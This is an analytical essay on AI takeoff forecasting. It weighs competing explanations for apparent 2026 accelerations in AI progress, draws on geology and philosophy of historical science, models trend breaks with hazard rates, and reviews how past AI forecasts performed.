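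OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their rate of progress once. If AI research were speeding itself up, one might expect the second doubling to build on the first, making the frontier advance four times as fast. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because they were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

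This is the best of the alternatives for Anthropic's scores, since it attributes two similar events to one known cause. However, Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before the break in its scores, so the explanation works only if Anthropic did not use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale until later that year. Its public test scores cannot show whether that happened. METR's finding about training compute does not settle the question either, because a company could shift computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning while the total kept growing at the same pace. Even for 2024, the effect of reasoning training is hard to isolate. Epoch AI, whose comparison of curves linked that speedup to reasoning models, notes that developers also began using more computing power to run their models during the same few months.

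Someone who rejects AI-driven research as the explanation needs a separate cause for each break, because reasoning training cannot have lowered OpenAI's pretraining loss and OpenAI's backlog cannot have raised Anthropic's capability scores. AI-driven research could in principle explain both breaks. This counts somewhat in its favor, but would count for more if the other causes were merely hypothetical. The Deccan eruptions and the asteroid impact both happened, and geologists would have been wrong to reject one just because a single cause is simpler.

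### From a faster rate to an intelligence explosion

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms requires both labor and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important and only labor has increased, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so AI must have multiplied labor by four to nine. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the present figure is about ten.

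Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which fits the necessary increase in labor. But people may overrate their own productivity, and if Tadepalli is right that experiments also received more computing power, the necessary increase is smaller.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The forecast can be this short because each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model. If the first takes a year, all the later ones fit into the next year, unless delays in training and building interrupt them. The extrapolation also assumes that one doubling is the first of many. In METR's main estimate, the index has grown at a new, constant rate since October 2025, which is not yet evidence that the rate keeps rising.

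Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people tend to draw together. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, for which Davidson finds strong evidence if METR is right. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even with a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson considers the evidence for this moderate, and traces it through three stages of the feedback loop:

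- **From capability to labor.** AI seems to have added much more research labor than Davidson would have expected from about two years' worth of progress on the index, so this stage looks considerably stronger than before.
- **From labor to research effort.** Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. This counts against the view that extra labor is almost useless without extra compute, but compute could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace.
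- **From research effort to capability.** If some of the acceleration came from unusually easy progress, then a given amount of effort now achieves slightly more than Davidson had thought.

People who doubt that AI caused the speedup have to conclude that ordinary research has become more productive, unless hiring or experimental computing power also grew much faster than before. That conclusion strengthens the third stage. Davidson thinks the loop may or may not keep accelerating progress, but expects automated research to make progress much faster either way.

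### Evidence from outside the laboratories

If AI is speeding up research in general, discoveries should also be accelerating in other fields, where the evidence doesn't depend on OpenAI's training schedule or Anthropic's redactions. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, written for METR, Cunningham and Rush (2026) looked for changes of slope in public records of discoveries. By August 2026, people were finding security flaws in software at a sharply higher rate. Mathematical discoveries had accelerated somewhat, though they are harder to count, and the study predates the many AI proofs of that autumn. Discoveries of optimizations, such as faster algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically.

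Finding optimizations is closer to the work of AI companies than finding security flaws is, so this last result is mild evidence against a large effect of AI on algorithmic research before the summer. The evidence is only mild because the study covers published discoveries, and a company that finds a better way to train AI has good reason to keep it secret. A count of security flaws also depends on how many people and programs are looking for them, so it can rise steeply just because searching has become easier.

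Prices are another possible trace, because companies should be willing to pay more to use a chip when better algorithms make it more productive. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd saw signs in spring 2026 that the price of computing power might be rising for this reason. Todd also thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration at that point. A rush of new customers could equally raise prices, so higher prices, like iridium, can have several causes.

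### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different forecasts for the next year or two.

| Explanation | OpenAI's pretraining loss | Capability scores | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up AI research | Keeps falling at least as fast as in 2026 | Rise faster again as companies put better AI to work on research | Progress holds a constant rate or slows while the AI doing research keeps improving |
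| Two years of delayed pretraining progress arrived at once | Slows to a fall of about 0.04 a year | No lasting change in the rate | Loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate long after the backlog should have run out |
| Reasoning training reached each company at a different time | No effect | Each company doubles its rate once, then keeps the new rate | OpenAI or Anthropic doubles its rate a second time |
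| Companies gave experiments more computing power | Falls faster while that computing power grows faster | Rise faster under the same condition | Progress stays fast after the growth in research compute slows |
| The measurements are flawed | The bend shrinks on other kinds of text | The bend shrinks on a fixed set of tasks | Unrelated tests show the same bend at the same date |

Most of these tests would take a long time, and the second and third explanations could both be true. AI companies could test the first one sooner. A company could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams three months before the other teams, then compare how many of each group's ideas improve the next training run. If the teams shared code and ideas, the effect would look smaller than it is, and the experiment would not show whether the gains compound. But it would measure what AI adds to research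 instead of relying on employees' impressions of their own productivity.

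## How much weight to give trends and mechanisms

The tests that could separate these explanations will take months or years, and people who have to plan for AI need odds before then. Geology is an imperfect source for those odds. It has many well-documented cases of both steady and sudden change, but geologists mostly explain past events, while AI forecasters try to predict one that has not happened.

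The philosopher Carol Cleland compares a past volcanic eruption with a future one in *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences* (2012). An explosive eruption leaves ash, debris and a crater, and a small part of this evidence is enough to show that it happened. Geologists can therefore be confident that Yellowstone erupted 2.1 million years ago. They find it much harder to predict the next eruption of Vesuvius, because a future eruption has left no records and depends on many conditions, some of them unknown, and the lack of any one could prevent it.

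A single event usually leaves many traces with that event as their common cause, so it is reasonable to search for a trace that one hypothesis explains better than its rivals. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, calls such a trace a "smoking gun". Geologists could hope to find one for the Cretaceous extinction, and shocked quartz is an example because one proposed cause explained it better than the rest.

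Explaining why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 is historical science in Cleland's sense, because the change has already happened and left traces such as training logs, computing bills and staff records. Forecasters can't use this method to predict when AI will automate AI research, because an event that hasn't happened has left no traces.

Even a past event can leave many traces without leaving any that would let us decide between two particular explanations, as *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) argues against Cleland. Anthropic's acceleration may be such a case, since METR saw the company's confidential evidence and still found that much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

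Historical scientists also tolerate failed predictions. *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (Cleland 2011) describes a test of the "snowball Earth" hypothesis, which holds that ice once covered the whole planet. Some geologists expected such a freeze to have stopped sediment from forming, but a team in Oman found layers that had built up fairly quickly. Supporters kept the hypothesis and argued about how complete the freeze had been. That is reasonable when background assumptions are uncertain and better evidence may turn up elsewhere. But if a forecaster revised the date of an AI takeoff in the same way after every failed prediction, no evidence could show that the forecast was wrong.

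### Few developers, and developers who read forecasts

Hunt could compare 53 fossil lineages. AI has a handful of leading developers, who buy similar chips, read the same papers and take the same tests. If *n* developers have progress that is correlated to degree *ρ*, they supply about as much evidence as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With five developers and a correlation of 0.8, this is 1.2. The 0.8 is only a guess, and fossil lineages are not fully independent either, since a change of climate can affect many of them at once. Still, a bend that appears at five AI companies may be little more than one observation.

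Unlike the trilobites that paleontologists study, AI developers can also react to what people expect of them. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast very fast progress in 2027 and also call for a pause, which would make the forecast wrong. A widely believed forecast can speed up progress by attracting investment or slow it down by prompting restrictions.

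Each side can also choose episodes that suit its case. A gradualist can cite Etna and a catastrophist can cite the Scablands, and both will have their geology right. Collecting more episodes would not help much. Simpson (1963) argues in *Historical Science* that laws of history are only summaries, with exceptions, because the same arrangement of conditions never recurs. One such law says that mammals adapting to colder climates evolve shorter feet, but 36 percent of the mammals in one biologist's study were exceptions. If a rule based on mammals is that unreliable for mammals, a count of floods and eruptions can't supply a probability for AI. Geology can still supply checks on reasoning, such as whether intermediate stages are missing and what trace would distinguish two causes.

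### Adding a possible break to a trend

Suppose AI will reach some milestone in four years if progress continues at its present rate, but a break that would permanently triple that rate could come at any time. The break's hazard, the chance per unit of time that it happens if it hasn't happened yet, is a constant 0.2 a year.

If the break comes after *s* years, there are 4 − *s* years of ordinary progress left, and AI covers them in a third of the time. The milestone arrives at

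*T* = *s* + (4 − *s*)/3 = (4 + 2*s*)/3.

It can arrive within two years only if *s* is at most 1, meaning the break comes in the first year. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 percent. If no break were possible, the chance of arrival within two years would be zero.

To find the median, the forecaster uses the time by which a break has an even chance of having happened, which is ln 2 ÷ 0.2, or 3.47 years. This gives *T* = (4 + 6.93)/3, or about 3.6 years, so the median has moved by only four months. The possible break would barely affect a plan based on the median, but someone who needs two years to prepare safeguards now has nearly a one in five chance of being too late.

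| Hazard per year | Chance of a break within four years | Chance of arrival within two years | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 1% | 4.0 years |
| 0.05 | 18% | 5% | 4.0 years |
| 0.1 | 33% | 10% | 4.0 years |
| 0.2 | 55% | 18% | 3.6 years |
| 0.4 | 80% | 33% | 2.5 years |

The median stays the same until the hazard passes 0.17, when a break within four years becomes more likely than not. Two forecasters with the same median can therefore give probabilities for the next two years that differ tenfold.

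The size of the break also affects the chance of an early arrival, though it barely changes the median. If the break only doubled the rate, the milestone could not arrive in less than two years, and the median would be 3.7 years. If it raised the rate tenfold, the chance of arrival within two years would be 30 percent, and the median would be 3.5 years.

The hazard may also change over time. Suppose it is 0.05 in the first year and 0.25 in each of the next three, because AI has to improve further before it can cause a break. The chance of a break within four years is still 55 percent, but the chance of arrival within two years drops to 5 percent.

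A believer in punctuated equilibrium would expect the rate to fall back after a burst. If the tripled rate lasts only one year, the milestone arrives at exactly two years for any burst that begins in the first year. For later bursts, it arrives when it would have if the rate had tripled permanently. The chance of arrival within two years is therefore still 18 percent. Whether the faster rate lasts matters much only for more distant milestones.

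Progress could also slow down, for instance if investors lost patience or governments imposed limits. Give this a hazard of 0.1 a year, let it halve the rate, and suppose for simplicity that only one change happens, whichever comes first. The chance of a speedup in the first year is now

(0.2 ÷ 0.3) × (1 − e^(−0.3)) = 17 percent.

If the slowdown comes first, after *s* years, the milestone arrives at *s* + 2(4 − *s*), or 8 − *s*. There is a 23 percent chance that it takes more than four years and a 15 percent chance that it takes more than six. The median is again exactly four years. A forecaster who reports only "four years" would give the same answer as someone who expects no changes.

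### Where the hazard comes from

A gradualist would probably start from historical frequency. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which would make the chance of arrival within two years a tenth of a percent. But those are jumps, while the example requires a lasting change of rate. AI's own record is more relevant but much shorter. METR's time horizons go back to 2019 and show one apparent bend, in 2024. One bend in about seven years suggests an annual hazard of 0.14, but with only one event, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.8. The chance of arrival within two years could then be anywhere from under 1 percent to 55 percent. That bend also roughly doubled the rate, while the example requires tripling.

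Christiano expects AI to speed up its own development gradually, so a forecaster who follows him should build most of the acceleration into the trend line and use the hazard rate for surprises. AI Impacts has named findings that would make it expect more surprises. One is a substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress, on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Another is a quantitative model of the feedback loop that implies very fast growth.

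A forecaster who follows Yudkowsky would base the hazard on a mechanism and raise it as AI approaches the threshold for improving itself. But nobody knows where that threshold is. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* calls this kind of dating "a hard call" and does not attempt it. That is honest, but it gives planners no value to put into the formula.

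Lifland and colleagues quantify a mechanism in which automation speeds up AI research, which in turn speeds up automation. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. They read METR's report on Anthropic as implying a speedup that large. The model's forecast had been too slow, so relying on a mechanism does not always lead to forecasts of faster progress.

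They then changed their forecasts a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that AI would reach what they call the "superhuman AI researcher" level before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the best human ones without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027. They were right to revise their forecasts after a result they had thought so unlikely. But the largest single reason for the change was METR's report, which was heavily redacted and gave a wide range of uncertainty.

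Expert judgment is the remaining source. In a small survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records on other subjects. The question was how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median answer was 20 percent among the specialists and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

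Converting these answers into hazards requires accounting for the two full years in the question. If the rate exactly triples, it has to do so by the end of 2026 to leave room for those years. That deadline fell about 1.4 years after METR published the survey, so the hazards are −ln(0.8)/1.4 = 0.16 and −ln(0.92)/1.4 = 0.06 per year. Someone who overlooked the two-year requirement and spread the same answers up to 2029 would get less than half of each. The groups' answers were closer when they were asked to suppose that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent, while the specialists' barely changed.

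A forecaster who can't choose between the camps can use both. Suppose annual hazards of 0.01 and 0.4 seem equally plausible. The chance of a break within one year is the average of 1 and 33 percent, or 17 percent. Averaging the hazards and treating the result as certain would overstate the chance. Over four years, it gives 56 percent instead of the correct 42. The weights should also change with experience. After one year without a break, the weight on 0.4 falls from 50 percent to 40.

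### How forecasts of AI progress have done

At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for that year in a survey that Epoch AI later analyzed. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
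| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

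The forecasts of test scores were good, but the forecasts of AI's effects on the world were much worse. Epoch AI suspects that some people got Cybench wrong because they went by how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in its scores. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Beliefs about takeoff apparently have little effect on one-year forecasts of test scores, so accurate forecasts for 2025 are weak evidence for either camp.

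Longer trends gave worse forecasts. METR's original seven-month doubling time implies growth of about 3.3-fold a year, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, growth since 2024 has been about tenfold a year. A forecast based on the older trend would have been too low by a factor of three after one year and nine or ten after two.

Experts seem to have made this mistake in spring 2026. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, they forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. A seven-month doubling time also gives 3.4 hours, though the forecasters may not have calculated it that way. On May 8, three days before the survey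 closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Cotra is much closer to the subject and was also too cautious about time horizons. In an August post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that their January forecast of time horizons at the end of the year already looked too low by early March. Cotra had also picked ten tasks in January, giving AI an 80 percent chance of managing each of five during 2026 and a 20 percent chance for each of the other five. If those odds were well calibrated, AI would manage about five of the ten by December. By mid-August it had clearly managed two, probably a third and arguably a fourth. Cotra thought that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead and practical planning, such as organizing a child's birthday party, only roughly on schedule.

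Other forecasts were too fast. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's self-assessment from early 2026, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By November, Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the same scenario. Both findings could be right because they measure different things, but taken alone they would give opposite impressions of the scenario's accuracy.

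Forecasters at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, similarly revised their views in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that AI would probably need a trend-breaking breakthrough to automate its own research before 2028. A later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reported that two rounds of new models had exceeded expectations. People who weigh each new model fairly can be expected to revise their views like this, but the revisions also show how far a year's evidence can move them.

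An accurate forecast of test results is also not enough to show what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons at work double every 131 days, as METR's did from 2023 onward, they lag the extrapolation by less than two years. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than that, so the lag may be widening.

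This record supports using trends, especially those fitted to recent data, for forecasts of a year or less on established tests. It is weak evidence about the hazard of a break. Even if the hazard were 0.2 per year, there would be a 45 percent chance of no break in four years, so four years of good one-year forecasts would not be surprising.

### Rules to fix in advance

The AI Futures Project found it useful to register its forecasts for 2025 before the year began, and did so again in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The 2025 survey still had problems. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question had no answer. The starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, was months old, and an up-to-date figure would have been $6.4 billion.

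The metric should be one that no single company can withdraw, and it should have a recent starting value and a named substitute in case it stops working. The substitute may be needed soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Because of the gap that Naam found, a forecaster who cares about AI at work should add a measure of real work.

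The test needs equally plain wording. One of Cotra's ten tasks was to write a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal could publish. AI later proved results that seemed good enough, but several people doubted it could explain them well enough to write the paper, so Cotra had to call the outcome ambiguous. Asking about the proof and the write-up separately would have avoided this. When testing for a change of rate, the forecaster should name the comparison period beforehand or correct for having searched for a breakpoint.

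We can set the threshold by calculation. Reasoning models have been gaining about 14 points a year on the Epoch index, or 3.5 a quarter. At triple that rate, they would gain 10.5 a quarter. If the threshold is halfway between, at 7 points, and a measured gain has a typical error of 2.8 points, a quarter at the old rate will cross the threshold about 11 percent of the time, and a quarter at the tripled rate about 89 percent.

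With a hazard of 0.2, the chance that the rate tripled around the start of any given quarter is about 5 percent. A gain above 7 points is about eight times as likely if the rate tripled as if it didn't, so seeing one raises that chance to 30 percent. A second such quarter, with independent errors, would raise it to 78 percent. If the first gain were below 7 points, the chance would fall from 5 percent to less than 1 percent. Over three years at the old rate, an observer should expect at least one false alarm, so a single gain above 7 points is not enough to conclude that the rate has tripled.

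The forecaster can also write down beforehand how the result will change the forecast. In the example, the milestone was four years away when the quarter began. If the rate has tripled, the milestone is now about 13 months away. After one quarter above the threshold, the forecaster would give that date a 30 percent weight and leave the rest of the forecast nearly unchanged. The rule for a slowdown should be just as definite. For instance, if the index gains less than 7 points in a full year while developers keep adding computing power, the forecaster raises the odds of a late arrival by an amount chosen in advance.
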